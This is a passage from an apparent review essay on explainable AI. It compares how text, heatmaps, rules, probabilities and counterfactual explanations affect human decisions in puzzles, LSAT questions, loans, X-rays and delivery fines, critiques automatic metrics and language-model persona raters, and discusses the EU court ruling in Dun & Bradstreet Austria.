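Dhar, Brandl and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Technocratic XAI*, offer a similar scheme with three questions: who needs the explanation, what they need explained, and how to deliver it. They sort recipients into developers, operators (such as doctors), validators (such as auditors) and subjects (such as patients), and suggest formats for each, such as numbers mainly for developers and text for the other three groups. They describe these pairings as starting points, and illustrate the scheme with an imagined case but do not test it.

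A hospital model estimates how likely a patient with heart failure is to return within 30 days. A clinician who receives a high-risk alert has to decide quickly whether to intervene. Dhar and colleagues choose a bar chart that ranks the factors behind the estimate, because clinicians are used to charts and the method takes little computation. The chart is a sensible choice for deciding whether to take the alert seriously, since the clinician may notice that the longest bar rests on an outdated lab result. It is less useful for deciding how to treat the patient, because the longest bar may be for age, which she can't change. A list of the factors she can change, with evidence about which treatments work, would help her more. Even a counterfactual would show only how the model's estimate would change, not how the patient's health would change.

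Both questions come from the same clinician. Dhar and colleagues consider goals as well as roles, but starting with the exact question makes such a difference harder to overlook. Their scheme is better at identifying people the hospital has left out. They point out that a design centred on the clinician may give the patient no explanation at all. The procedure above takes the recipient as given, so it would not reveal that the hospital had chosen too few recipients.

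### Results that would count against the theory

To test the theory, researchers have to count the steps each format requires, as Larkin and Simon did for the pulleys, and predict which format will work better before they run the experiment. Otherwise, they can easily explain any result afterwards by saying that the better format must have fitted the task.

The two informationally equivalent letters would make a good test of whether the number of steps predicts how easy a question is. Applicants with the bars should be faster at naming the factor that counted most, and those with the counterfactuals should be faster at naming a sufficient income. If applicants with one letter were faster on both questions, the number of steps would be a poor guide, and something else, such as familiarity, would probably matter more.

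The differences between formats should also grow with the amount to search. If an ordered chart beats an unordered one by as much with three entries as with forty, reduced search doesn't explain its advantage.

Adding definitions should help applicants but slow down experienced officers. If it helped both groups equally, the expertise reversal effect found in lessons about circuits would not apply to explanations of decisions.

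A link to the original record should lead officers to correct more of the program's mistakes than a longer description of the same reason would. But the link should help only with mistakes that the record reveals. The payment record doesn't show out-of-date incomes, so if officers also corrected more decisions based on those, the link would probably be making them more suspicious in general. In that case, we would expect them to overrule more correct decisions too.

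Spoken explanations provide another test, because a listener can't glance back at an earlier sentence. Speech should do about as well as text when an explanation gives a single reason, and fall behind as the number of reasons grows. Rajhans and Khawarey (2026), in *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Comparing Voice and Text Explainability*, report that text is more efficient and that voice brings trust closer to the level the system's reliability warrants. But they simulated both the explanations and the listeners, so their results depend on their assumptions about how people respond to speech. Testing those assumptions would require an experiment with real listeners.

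## Experiments that compare text, pictures, rules and numbers

According to the theory, a format helps when it spares the recipient steps that they would find hard. Experiments comparing formats on puzzles, loan applications, X-rays and boiled eggs give little support to a cruder version of the theory, in which pictures suit visual problems and words suit verbal ones. The results are harder to interpret as tests of the theory itself, because researchers who change the format of an explanation nearly always change its content as well.

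### Visual puzzles and logic questions

In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) compared formats on a visual task and a verbal one. The visual task used RAVEN puzzles, in which the solver works out the pattern in a grid, for instance that each row gains a triangle, and chooses the missing last panel from eight options. The verbal task used logic questions from the LSAT, the admission test for US law schools. In both, students worked on ten hard problems with an AI that was right about six and wrong about four. The researchers got this mix by selecting problems and did not alter the AI's answers.

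A hundred students, split into five groups of 20, did the puzzles. One group worked without the AI. The others saw the AI's answer, either by itself or with a written explanation, a heatmap, or the AI's probability for each option. The group without the AI solved 24.6% of the puzzles, and the groups with it solved between 53.5% and 60.5%. None of the groups that saw an added format did significantly better than the group that saw only the answer.

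Another 80 students answered the LSAT questions, in four groups of 20. Those who read the AI's written explanations got 72.5% of the questions right, compared with 48.5% for those who saw only the AI's answer.

The table splits some of these results into two parts. Error recovery is the share of the AI's wrong answers that people replaced with the right answer.

| Task and format | AI's right answers accepted | Error recovery | Accuracy |
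|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzles, written explanation | 84.2% | 16.2% | 57.0% |
| Puzzles, probabilities | 75.8% | 37.5% | 60.5% |
| LSAT, answer alone | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| LSAT, AI's written explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |
| LSAT, expert's written explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| LSAT, probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |

On the puzzles, people with probabilities corrected 30 of the 80 wrong answers their group saw, while people with written explanations corrected 13 of 80. The differences in error recovery fell just short of significance (p = 0.055), and each person saw only four wrong answers. With groups this small, the study would also usually have missed a difference in accuracy of less than about 14 percentage points.

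The puzzle experiment also used different models for different formats. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a language model, supplied the answers and the text for the group with written explanations. DCNet, an image network trained on such puzzles, supplied the answers for the groups with heatmaps and probabilities. If Claude's mistakes were more plausible than DCNet's, people would have corrected fewer of them whatever the format.

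The LSAT comparison is cleaner, because ChatGPT-5 supplied the answers for every group. But Cohen and colleagues report the same test result, H = 22.30, for both accuracy and error recovery, which seems to be a mistake, since two different outcomes would hardly ever agree to two decimal places. The effect sizes for accuracy imply a value of about 22 to 24, so the printed figure probably belongs to accuracy. For error recovery, a rough check that treats each decision as independent gives p = 0.07 across the four groups. The gain in accuracy is therefore convincing, more so than the gain in error recovery.

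### Why text helped with one task and not the other

Cohen and colleagues suggest that the LSAT explanations worked because both the questions and the explanations were in words, whereas someone who reads about a visual puzzle has to translate the sentences back into shapes. They add that the two studies differed in too many ways to show that this was the cause.

Another possible cause is the instructions given to the models. For the puzzles, the researchers asked Claude to explain its chosen answer in three or four lines. For the LSAT, they asked ChatGPT-5 for a sentence or two about each of the four options. So when ChatGPT-5 was wrong, readers could still compare what it wrote about the right answer with the question, whereas when Claude was wrong, they had only an argument for a wrong answer. The LSAT readers therefore had more of what they needed to correct a mistake, and the same might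 have been true in another format.

The probabilities also differed in content. DCNet often spread its probabilities over several options, so people could see when it was unsure. ChatGPT-5 often gave a very high probability to a wrong answer, and such a probability doesn't help people in any format.

The heatmaps are the clearest counterexample to the rule that pictures suit visual problems. The researchers made them by blanking out one small square of a panel at a time and measuring how much DCNet's score for its answer changed. The colours show which squares affected the score, but the solver needs to know the pattern. Someone who sees that the third panel is bright red still has to count the triangles. A different picture, with arrows from row to row and numbered triangles, would save the solver several steps.

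People could have made better use of the AI's probabilities. Cohen and colleagues took the answers of the 20 people who had seen them and replaced each with the AI's answer whenever the AI's most probable option led the next by more than 10 percentage points. This rule would have raised accuracy from 60.5% to 69.5%. The screen showed everything the rule needed, but people had to compare the probabilities themselves and decide what to do. A message such as "The AI is nearly undecided here, so check this one yourself" might have helped them more than eight numbers, though nobody tested it.

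In a smaller study, 27 master's students first solved a puzzle alone, then saw the AI's answer, and then saw either a written explanation or a heatmap. They could change their answer after each step.

| | Accuracy | Confidence (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Alone | 37.0% | 3.66 |
| After the AI's answer | 49.8% | 3.61 |
| After the explanation | 48.8% | 3.81 |

The explanations made people more confident but no more accurate. Part of that rise may have come from having longer to think, since nobody got a third look without an explanation. People's initial confidence made a bigger difference. When the AI disagreed with them, the least confident switched to its answer 82% of the time and the most confident 36%. The researchers found no sign that this pattern differed between text and heatmaps.

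Participants had also read that the AI was about 76% accurate. This was roughly the average accuracy of two models: DCNet, which scored 88% on a standard set of puzzles, and Claude, which had solved 10 of 16. People therefore had the same reason to trust the written explanations as the heatmaps, although Claude, which produced the written ones, was worse at the task.

### The same advice as a chart, a rule and a sentence

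Chakraborty, Koelle and colleagues (2025), in *Explanation Format Does Not Matter; But Explanations Do*, came closer to holding content constant. Their 213 participants operated an imaginary egg cooker with six settings, including the mass of the egg, its starting temperature and the altitude. For each egg, such as an ostrich egg, a program recommended settings, some of which were slightly off. Participants had up to five attempts to correct these and get a perfect soft-boiled egg. After each attempt they learned whether the egg was undercooked or overcooked.

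Participants first cooked three eggs with only the recommended settings. They then cooked three more with advice about which settings to change and which to leave alone. A third got this advice as rules, with a range for each setting worth changing. Another third got the same ranges in sentences. The rest got a bar chart that used colour to separate the two kinds of setting and bar length to show how much each setting mattered.

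People cooked 29% of the eggs perfectly without advice and 54% with it. When they succeeded, they needed 2.39 attempts on average without advice, 1.47 with rules, 1.56 with the chart and 1.72 with sentences. The three formats did not differ significantly in success, attempts, perceived understanding, trust or workload.

Part of the improvement with advice may have come from practice, because the eggs without advice always came first. The researchers varied the eggs so that nobody could reuse the same settings, but people could still get used to the machine. Each group had the same amount of practice, so it doesn't affect the comparison between formats.

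The title still claims more than the data support. Success rates varied from person to person, with a standard deviation of about 32 percentage points. With 71 people in each group, the study would have missed a true difference of 10 points between two formats about half the time.

The result also conflicts with the theory less than it seems to. The theory predicts that formats will differ more when there is more to search, and six settings take little searching in any format. Chakraborty and colleagues mention that industrial systems often have more than 25 settings, so a cooker with 25 dials would be a harder test. They also didn't measure how long people took. Presentation affected speed more clearly than accuracy in the earlier experiments with rules about aliens' meals and in those on the effort of reading graphs and tables. People given sentences may therefore have cooked as many perfect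 eggs as people given rules, but taken longer over each one.

### Different content in the same format

Unlike the egg study, which changed the format and hardly changed the content, the LSAT study compares different content in the same format. Two of its groups read written explanations of the same ChatGPT-5 answers. ChatGPT-5 wrote the explanations for one group, and the other group's came from the earlier study by Bansal and colleagues, who had shortened the text of a commercial preparation guide to two sentences at most and written the explanations of wrong options themselves. The first group got 72.5% of the questions right and the second 55.5%. This 17-point gap is more than twice the largest gap between formats on the puzzles.

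Researchers often compare "styles" of explanation, which differ in content even when they look like formats. Chae, Lee and colleagues (2025) compared three styles in *The Role of Explanation Styles and Perceived Accuracy on Decision Making*. They work on predictive process monitoring, which uses records of past cases to forecast how a current one will turn out. In a task close to our loan example, 179 people judged four loan applications with the help of a model trained on applications to a Dutch financial institution. The model was right about two and wrong about two. People made each decision before and after seeing an explanation in one of the three styles: the importance of each feature, an if-then rule, or a counterfactual.

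Counterfactuals increased the number of right decisions out of four by 0.31 (p = 0.002). Feature importance increased it by about 0.2 and rules by about 0.05, but neither change was significant. People were most satisfied with the rules and least satisfied with the counterfactuals, so their ratings were again a misleading measure of which explanations helped.

Chae and colleagues tested only whether each style improved on people's first decisions. They didn't compare the improvements with each other, so their results don't show that counterfactuals work best. A rough calculation from their effect sizes suggests that chance could easily produce the gap between counterfactuals and feature importance (p of about 0.5). Even the gap between counterfactuals and rules is uncertain (p of about 0.1).

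They also told half the participants that the model was 96% accurate and the other half that it was 63% accurate, although everyone used the same model. After reading counterfactuals, people who believed the higher figure made 1.85 correct decisions out of four, slightly fewer than expected by chance, while those who believed the lower figure made 2.84. Most of this gap existed before anyone saw an explanation (1.70 against 2.39), so the stated accuracy seems to have mattered more than the style of explanation.

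Counterfactuals may still have an advantage here. The person deciding wants to know whether to doubt the prediction, and a counterfactual can show that a small change in income would have reversed it. A list of important features doesn't show how close the decision was. If that is why counterfactuals helped, the lender could get the same benefit by adding "This applicant was one point short" to a bar chart.

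### Reports, boxes and heatmaps on X-rays

Wagner and Schlippe (2026), in *A User-Centric Analysis of Explainability in AI-Based Medical Image Diagnosis*, asked 33 people to rate ways of explaining an AI's diagnosis from a chest X-ray. About 15% of them were medical students and the rest were doctors. They rated each explanation from 1 to 5 on four scales:

| | Easy to understand | Complete | Speeds up diagnosis | Usable in practice |
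|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 3.24 | 1.85 | 2.64 | 2.64 |
| Heatmap | 2.73 | 2.03 | 2.06 | 2.42 |
| Box around the suspicious area | 3.67 | 2.91 | 3.36 | 3.55 |
| Written report | 3.70 | 3.24 | 3.06 | 3.36 |
| Chatbot | 3.67 | 2.76 | 2.73 | 2.76 |
| Box and report | 4.18 | 3.91 | 3.82 | 3.88 |

Participants rated heatmaps below no explanation on three of the four scales. Boxes were rated differently, even though both formats mark a place on the image and so have similar content. With a heatmap, the doctor has to decide where the important region ends and what the paler colours mean. A box removes both decisions, and it looks like the marks that human colleagues make. But the published examples of the two formats show different diseases, so the images may account for some of the difference in ratings.

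The study also recorded what participants decided, using one correct and one incorrect AI diagnosis for each format. Half of the participants trusted the incorrect diagnoses. Heatmaps led to the most wrong decisions. With a box and a report, the format participants liked best, 32% of decisions were still wrong and another 20% were partly wrong. With so few cases per format, one easy X-ray could make a format look good.

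A written report can reveal a mistake that a heatmap can't. In one of Wagner and Schlippe's examples, the AI diagnoses atelectasis (a partial collapse of the lung), but the accompanying report describes a small pneumothorax (air trapped outside the lung) and otherwise clear lungs. A doctor who reads both can see that the report doesn't support the diagnosis, whereas a coloured patch over the lung would fit either condition.

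Fluent text can also discourage people from checking the evidence themselves. *Fool Me Once?* (Kayser and colleagues, 2024) gave 85 healthcare practitioners AI advice on chest X-rays with a written explanation, a heatmap or both. The written explanations led people to rely too much on the AI, and adding a heatmap reduced the problem. How useful an explanation was also depended on how much of it was correct and whether correct explanations tended to accompany correct advice.

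This result seems to conflict with the LSAT study, in which text helped people most, but the difference may reflect how hard the text was to check more than any general strength or weakness of text. An LSAT reader has the whole argument in front of her and can check each sentence of the explanation against it in seconds. A doctor reading text about an X-ray has to find what it describes in the image, which takes time and skill.

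Heatmaps do well where checking is easy. *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel, 2026) cites an experiment by Senoner and colleagues in which inspectors looked for faults on circuit boards. Heatmaps raised the inspectors' balanced accuracy, the average of their success rates on faulty and faultless boards, from 88.6% to 96.3%. Inspectors know what a good board looks like, so they can see whether a part is missing once they know where to look. Someone solving a RAVEN puzzle can already see every panel but struggles to find the pattern, which a heatmap doesn't show.

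### Adding one format to another

Szymanski, Millecamp and Verbert (2021), in *Visual, Textual or Hybrid*, found that lay users preferred visual explanations to text but performed significantly worse with them. These users understood explanations that combined the two better than pictures alone, so their preference for pictures did not justify leaving out the text.

Recipients sometimes rate an explanation as less usable when it includes a second format. Participants in Wagner and Schlippe's study rated a box as more usable alone (3.55) than with a chatbot (2.64), and a report as more usable alone (3.36) than with a heatmap (2.88).

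Truss and colleagues showed 128 people explanations of seven AI systems, for uses such as credit scoring and fault detection. They showed each explanation once as a chart or heatmap alone and once with added text by GPT-5.6 Sol, a language model from OpenAI. With the text, average perceived understanding rose from 3.61 to 3.96 out of 5, and trust in the prediction rose from 3.76 to 4.01. Both rose in all seven cases. The results were similar for the 75 people who passed every check on their attention and honesty.

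Participants didn't have to use the explanations for any task, so the study can't show whether the text improved their understanding or only their belief that they understood. The text also went well beyond the charts by explaining what each system was for, how to read the chart and what the result meant in practice. The text about circuit boards even cited the improvement in inspectors' accuracy, which gave readers a new reason to trust the system whether or not they could now read the heatmap. Perceived understanding also rose most in this case.

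The text had six short parts, but people spent only about 5% longer on pages that included it, a difference that could be due to chance. Either the text saved them nearly as much time on the chart as it took to read, or many of them skimmed it. A few questions about each chart would have shown which explanation was right.

People who seldom used tools for explaining AI gained most from the text. This resembles the expertise reversal effect from the lessons about circuits, except that experienced users also gained, though less. Their initial ratings were also higher, which left less room for improvement on a five-point scale.

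Two helpful additions can also work badly together. Yang, Lu and Cooke (2025), in *Demystifying AI for the Workforce*, tested explanations of an AI's decisions on 1,107 gig workers. According to Journal of Management Studies' *When AI Becomes Your Boss*, they worked for a large food-delivery platform in China. The South Korean newspaper Dong-A Ilbo describes the messages, which explained why the AI had fined a rider for a late delivery. They varied in two ways:

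- A factual message gave the reason for the fine, which was that the delivery was three minutes late. A counterfactual one added that the rider could have avoided the fine by taking only orders he could deliver on time.
- A local message gave details of this delivery, which was 3 minutes and 15 seconds late. A global one gave the general rule that late deliveries lead to fines.

Riders accepted the decision more readily when the message was counterfactual rather than factual, and when it was local rather than global. But riders whose message was both counterfactual and local reacted against the decision. Yang and colleagues attribute this to cognitive overload, because these riders had to process a hypothetical case and precise personal data at once. Macquarie University's *TMI AI* adds that gig workers often have to make quick decisions in traffic, with little or no access to a human manager.

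Overload is a surprising explanation for the effect of a two-sentence message. A rider may just feel that the AI is blaming him when it tells him he was 3 minutes and 15 seconds late and should have chosen his orders better. The researchers could separate these explanations by asking riders afterwards what the message said, since overloaded riders should remember it badly and offended ones might remember it very well.

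As with the court rulings, riders' acceptance doesn't show that they benefited. A fairer test would include some fines that riders ought to contest, such as fines for delays the restaurant caused.

### How the theory's predictions fared

The table puts the experiments side by side:

| Task | Recipients | Formats or styles | Content held equal? | Outcome measured | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
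| Visual puzzles | 100 students, 20 of them without AI | Answer alone, text, heatmap, probabilities | No, and the models differed | Accuracy | No format clearly better than the answer alone |
| Visual puzzles in stages | 27 students | Text or heatmap after the answer | No | Accuracy and confidence | Only confidence rose |
| LSAT questions | 80 students | Answer alone, AI's text, expert's text, probabilities | No | Accuracy | AI's text clearly best |
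| Egg cooker | 213 people online | Chart, rules, sentences | Nearly | Perfect eggs and attempts | No clear difference |
| Loan decisions | 179 students, researchers and people online | Feature importance, rules, counterfactuals | No | Right decisions, before and after | Clear gain only with counterfactuals, but no direct comparison |
| Chest X-rays | 33 doctors and medical students | Eight formats and no explanation | No | Mostly ratings | Box with report rated highest |
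| Chest X-rays | 85 healthcare practitioners | Text, heatmap, both | No | Reliance on the AI | Too much reliance with text, less with both |
| Reading charts | 128 people online | Chart with and without text | No, the text added facts | Perceived understanding and trust | Both rose with text |
| Fines for late delivery | 1,107 riders | Factual or counterfactual, local or global | No | Acceptance of the fine | Each addition helped, but not both together |

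The only experiment that came close to holding content equal found no clear difference between formats. Wherever people clearly did better with one explanation than another, the two also contained different information. Many apparent effects of format are therefore probably effects of content. One experiment with boiled eggs can't show that this is true of all of them, especially since it didn't measure how quickly people worked, and older experiments that presented the same numbers in tables and charts did find differences in speed.

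The prediction about checking has the best support. Text helped with the LSAT, where people could check it against the question, and heatmaps helped with circuit boards, where an inspector could look at the part. But these experiments also differ in many other ways, and their researchers didn't vary how hard checking was while keeping everything else the same, as the researchers who used mazes did.

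The study of charts gives some support to the prediction that extra text helps beginners more than experienced people, though only from ratings. The stronger form of the prediction is that extra text hinders experienced users, and the study found no sign of that.

Two other predictions remain untested: that formats differ more when there is more to search, and that the best format for the same content depends on the question.

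## Judging on the recipient's behalf: metrics, language models and courts

In the experiments so far, researchers at least questioned people who had seen the explanations. More often, someone or something else judges on the recipient's behalf: the researcher who designed the explanation, a program that calculates a score, a language model that simulates the reader, or a judge in court. A researcher or a judge may have information the loan applicant lacks, such as the lender's formula. But only the applicant remembers whether she made the payment on time, and nobody else can be certain how she will interpret the letter.

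### How often researchers test explanations on people

In *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* (2025), Suh, Hurley and colleagues at MIT Lincoln Laboratory tried to count the explainable AI papers that include a test on people. They spent three months with a professional librarian refining two searches of Scopus, a large database of research papers. The first was for papers whose title or abstract contained "XAI", or words like "explainable" and "interpretable" close to "AI" or "machine learning". It returned 18,254 papers, not counting reviews and papers in languages other than English.

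The second search kept only papers that also had a word for a person, such as "human" or "user", just before a word for a test, such as "experiment", "evaluation" or "interview". That left 253 papers, and three researchers scored each one. They set aside 16 as off topic and found a study with people in 128 of the remaining 237. Those 128 papers are 0.7% of all 18,254.

The true share is probably higher. The second search would miss an abstract that mentions a "user study", because "study" was not among the words for a test. It would also miss "We asked 40 clinicians to compare two charts", or any experiment that the abstract leaves out. Many of the 18,254 papers presumably apply an existing method, for example to find which factors predict crop yields, and offer no new explanation to test.

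Suh and colleagues argue that even a tenfold error would raise the share only to 7%. But they also cite Nauta and colleagues' survey of 300 papers from leading AI conferences, which found that one paper in five had tested its method with users. The two surveys cover different papers, so both figures could be right. One could check by reading a random 300 of the 18,001 papers that the second search left out. If 15 of them included a study with people, the true share would be about 5.6%.

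Some of the 128 studies were also weak. In 13 of them the authors didn't report how many people took part. Others had only two or three experts, and many used students in place of the pilots or doctors who would receive the explanations. Many researchers asked participants little more than whether they found the method explainable, or compared its explanations with obviously worse ones, such as ones with grammatical errors. Since people's ratings are often a poor guide to what helps them, such a study adds little to the developer's own opinion.

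Some developers who skipped human tests argued that their method was explainable by design. A developer can check whether an explanation is true because she has the model. It is harder for her to guess how a stranger will interpret it, since people who know something tend to overestimate how many others know it. Even involving experts in the design may not be enough, as Suh and colleagues cite evidence that experts can be vastly overconfident about how well they understand explanation methods they helped to create.

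### What an automatic score measures

Researchers can calculate some scores from the explanation and the model alone. One of these, MoRF ("most relevant first"), extends the replacement test from single entries to a whole ranking. The researcher replaces the inputs one after another, starting with the one ranked highest in the explanation, and records how much the output has changed after each step.

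For the loan applicant, we can replace her entries with the average applicant's, one at a time, in the order the explanation ranks them. If the explanation ranks the missed payment first, then income, address and job, her score moves 15, 25, 31 and 31 points from the original 49, an average of 25.5. If it ranks her job first and keeps the others in order, her score moves 0, 15, 25 and 31 points, an average of 17.75. The lower average shows that the second ranking is flawed.

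Another common score, stability, measures how little an explanation changes when the case changes slightly. It would not reveal that the sentence about her job was false, because a lender that wrote "You have been in your job too briefly" to everyone it refused would have perfectly stable explanations.

Neither score depends on the reader, so both would stay the same even if the recipient couldn't understand the lender's letter. Other scores are meant to measure what readers find hard, for example by counting the conditions in a rule, but the few studies that compare scores with people's performance are discouraging. In the experiment with rules about aliens' meals and medicines, a count of lines would have predicted difficulty poorly, because new concepts slowed people far more than extra lines did.

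Giang Nguyen, Daeyoung Kim and Anh Nguyen found a similar result for heatmaps in 2021. They had people use heatmaps to decide whether a program had recognised the object in a photograph. The usual automatic scores correlated poorly with how well the people and the program did together. So a high score can be good evidence that an explanation has some technical property, but researchers still have to find out whether that property helps anyone.

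### A language model in four roles

Fleischhauer, Zharova and colleagues (2026), in *XAI-ARENA*, used a language model to rate explanations, hoping to cover the same range of qualities as a questionnaire at a much lower cost. Their procedure has six steps:

1. Train a model to make predictions, for example about which customers will leave a telephone company.
2. Generate explanations of it. Three methods explain single predictions: SHAP, LIME, and a program called DiCE that produces counterfactuals. Two others describe the model as a whole, by showing how its predictions change with one input or how much accuracy it loses when that input is shuffled.
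3. Combine each explanation with its context: the task, the type of model, the name of the explanation method and, for single predictions, the prediction and some details of the case.
4. Add a persona. GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model, receives the instruction to be a developer, a data scientist, a manager or an end user.
5. Ask GPT-5.4 to rate the explanation from 1 to 7 for simplicity, clarity, adequacy for the task, help in trusting the model neither too much nor too little, help in deciding what to do (actionability), transparency, faithfulness and overall interpretability, with a sentence of justification for each.
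6. Compare the averages.

This produced 17,252 sets of eight ratings. In a sample prompt, GPT-5.4 plays an end user who sees why a model expects a customer to stay. According to one of the counterfactuals, the prediction would have been different if the customer had online backup, paperless billing and total charges of about 8,285 instead of 221. But another entry still lists the customer as having no internet service, which online backup requires, and a real customer might well notice the contradiction.

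For each quality, Fleischhauer and colleagues calculated how much of the variation in the ratings went with the persona and, separately, how much went with the explanation method:

| Quality rated | Persona | Explanation method |
|---|---|---|
| Simplicity | 71% | 19% |
| Interpretability | 63% | 14% |
| Clarity | 60% | 11% |
| Actionability | 47% | 32% |
| Trust calibration | 30% | 52% |
| Adequacy for the task | 21% | 65% |
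| Faithfulness | 7% | 87% |
| Transparency | 4% | 81% |

This pattern makes sense, since the reader should affect how simple an explanation seems but not how faithful it is. But a language model would also produce a sensible pattern if it relied only on what people write about explanations in general, and not on these particular ones.

The faithfulness ratings are the clearest case. GPT-5.4 was given the explanation and the name of the method, but it couldn't run the model being explained, so it couldn't check whether the explanation was faithful. It still rated SHAP 2.2 points higher than LIME on average. When Fleischhauer and colleagues compared the faithfulness ratings for these two methods with automatic scores, the ratings rose with stability (rank correlations of 0.66 to 0.75) but had almost no relation to MoRF (−0.13), the score that tests an explanation against the model's behaviour.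 The researchers suggest that the link with stability may partly reflect SHAP's generally higher stability and ratings.

Jacovi and Goldberg's objection to human raters applies here too, because a rater with only the explanation to judge by measures plausibility. One could test this by swapping the two methods' names or by shuffling the importance figures among the inputs. If the faithfulness ratings followed the names, or stayed high after the shuffle, they would reflect the methods' reputation.

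The format results suggest the same problem. GPT-5.4 rated explanations higher on all eight qualities, including faithfulness, when they included a plot as well as text. A plot can't make the figures a more accurate account of the model, though it can make them clearer. The order of the explanations hardly changed, with correlations of 0.89 to 0.96 between the two formats for each method. Adding a plot therefore seems to have raised the ratings fairly evenly, so they give a designer little help in deciding which explanations need one.

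### Where the correlation of 0.69 comes from

Fleischhauer and colleagues also collected ratings from 48 people on Prolific, a website that recruits paid participants for research. Each person rated six explanations of the same case from the telephone company, including four that had only text. The team averaged the ratings of each text-only explanation on each of the eight qualities, and these 32 averages correlated at 0.69 with the matching averages from GPT-5.4.

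That sounds like good agreement about which explanations are better, but such a figure can be high even when people and model disagree about exactly that. Suppose both rate two refusal letters for clarity and transparency:

| | People | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Letter A, clarity | 6 | 5 |
| Letter B, clarity | 5 | 6 |
| Letter A, transparency | 3 | 2 |
| Letter B, transparency | 2 | 3 |

People rated letter A higher than letter B for both clarity and transparency, while the model rated letter B higher for both. The rank correlation across the four rows is still 0.6, because people and the model both gave higher ratings for clarity than for transparency. That correlation would not help a lender choose between the letters, and a lender that followed the model would choose the wrong one.

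Looking at each quality separately is therefore more informative. People and GPT-5.4 ranked the four explanations in the same order for simplicity and for transparency. The correlation was only 0.39 for clarity and −0.89 for actionability, where the model's order was close to the reverse of people's. With four explanations, two random rankings agree perfectly one time in 24, and Fleischhauer and colleagues call these figures exploratory. Still, actionability matters most to an applicant who wants to know what to do next, and these results show no sign that the model could judge it on her behalf.

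Two of the six explanations that people rated included a plot, but the reported correlation leaves them out. The correlation is therefore not evidence for the finding that plots improve explanations.

Different language models don't always agree either. When the team gave the same prompts to Claude Opus 4.7 and Mistral Small 4, the models' ratings of faithfulness correlated at 0.42, but their ratings of overall interpretability were essentially uncorrelated (−0.02). A developer who used one model to choose the most understandable explanation could easily choose a different explanation with the other.

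### Why a model playing an end user is not evidence about end users

GPT-5.4 rated explanations 1.84 points lower for simplicity in the role of end user than in the role of developer. Fleischhauer and colleagues call this a pronounced gap between stakeholders, which supports earlier research on how people's needs vary with their expertise and goals.

But the prompt for this role begins "You are an end user with no technical background" and describes someone who just wants a clear, simple explanation. A language model that follows these instructions will give lower marks to anything technical. Its ratings would be the same even if real customers understood bar charts perfectly well, so they aren't evidence that customers don't understand them.

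In the human study, the team averaged the ratings of adults recruited online and compared the result with GPT-5.4's average over all four roles. Nobody has compared the ratings GPT-5.4 gave as an end user with those of real end users, or its ratings as a developer with those of real developers. A study with 50 people from each group could show whether the 1.84-point gap also appears among real people.

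A persona also leaves out how much people within a group differ. The people who rated film explanations hardly agreed with each other, although they all had the same role. When a real applicant misunderstands a letter, it is usually because of something she already believes, for instance that time in a job always counts. A designer can write such a belief into a prompt only after learning that applicants hold it.

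Fleischhauer and colleagues recommend their method for screening large numbers of explanations and choosing which to test on people, not as a replacement for human studies. This is reasonable for faults that are visible on the page. GPT-5.4 might well detect the customer with online backup and no internet, and a lender could correct that before sending anything out. But if the screening favors the wrong quality, as it may with actionability, it could remove the explanations that would have done best with people.

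### What practitioners make of the scores

People who use automatic scores at work also have doubts about them. For *ExCritique*, Hossain, Mudireddy and Hoque (2026) interviewed nine AI researchers and practitioners: five scientists at large technology companies, two professors and two doctoral students. Three had never evaluated explanations directly and spoke from similar work, such as judging translations or summaries.

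All nine said that automated judges were becoming popular. Those in industry almost always used them by default, because projects move too fast for human ratings. One professor has people rate a small part of the data, then compares their ratings with the automatic ones. Several found the scores hard to interpret. "The most important issue is making sense of the score," said one, who also wanted the system to show how it had reached the score. Another trusted a score if it agreed with their own judgment, but someone who does this consistently will ignore the scores that could correct their mistakes.

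Hossain and colleagues then built a tool for examining scores of explanations that a model gives for its answers about pictures. One of the scores, contrastiveness, measures how strongly an explanation supports the model's answer compared with the other options:

contrastiveness = support for the model's answer / total support for all the answers

For one picture, the right answer was that a cow and a sheep were competing, but the model answered that they had a symbiotic relationship. Another program estimated that the explanation supported "symbiotic" with a probability of 0.915 and "competitive" with 0.995. The score was therefore 0.915 / (0.915 + 0.995) = 0.48, which correctly suggests that the explanation supports both answers.

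The same formula gives full marks to an explanation that argues one-sidedly for a wrong answer. When asked which of two solutions had the higher concentration of green particles, the model wrongly answered that they were equal, and its explanation scored 1.00. A second score measures the share of relevant objects that the explanation mentions. The explanation about the cow and the sheep scored 1.00 on this measure because it named both animals, though it was wrong about how they were related.

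In a trial of the tool, 16 people, mostly doctoral students, looked for faulty explanations and questionable scores. In ten minutes they flagged 2.4 cases on average, against 1.7 with a plain spreadsheet (p = 0.04). The tool led people to find more to criticise and perhaps also made them better critics, but nobody checked whether the flagged cases were real faults. People found these cases by looking at the picture, the answer and the explanation together, and an average score for a thousand explanations would have hidden them.

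### A telephone contract for €10 a month

A court, unlike a metric, can hear from the person who received the explanation. In Austria, a mobile phone company refused a €10-a-month contract to a customer called CK in the court papers. The company relied on an automated assessment of her credit by the firm Dun & Bradstreet.

The GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in fully automated decisions. Dun & Bradstreet had told CK that it had given equal weight to certain facts about her. It also gave her a score that showed very good credit, which was hard to reconcile with the refusal. An Austrian court ruled in 2019 that the firm had broken the law, but the city of Vienna, which had to enforce the ruling, decided that the firm had already told her enough. CK went to court again, and the Vienna court asked the EU's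 highest court what counts as "meaningful" information.

An expert appointed by the Vienna court had proposed that CK receive her data, the mathematical formula, the value the firm had given her for each factor, and the ranges within which different data counted as the same. The expert also proposed giving her a list of scores from the six months before and the six months after hers, so that she could check all this.

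In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22, 27 February 2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that CK has a right to a concise and intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to her data. The explanation must let her understand which of her personal data the firm used in the decision. The Court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), adds "how they have been used", which seems a natural part of the requirement, but the release isn't binding.

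A complex formula or a detailed description of every step is not enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. A firm also cannot excuse itself by saying that its system is complicated. The lender's formula in our example has only three inputs that count, and many applicants could follow it with a little help. But a bank that disclosed all the millions of numbers inside a neural network would not have explained anything.

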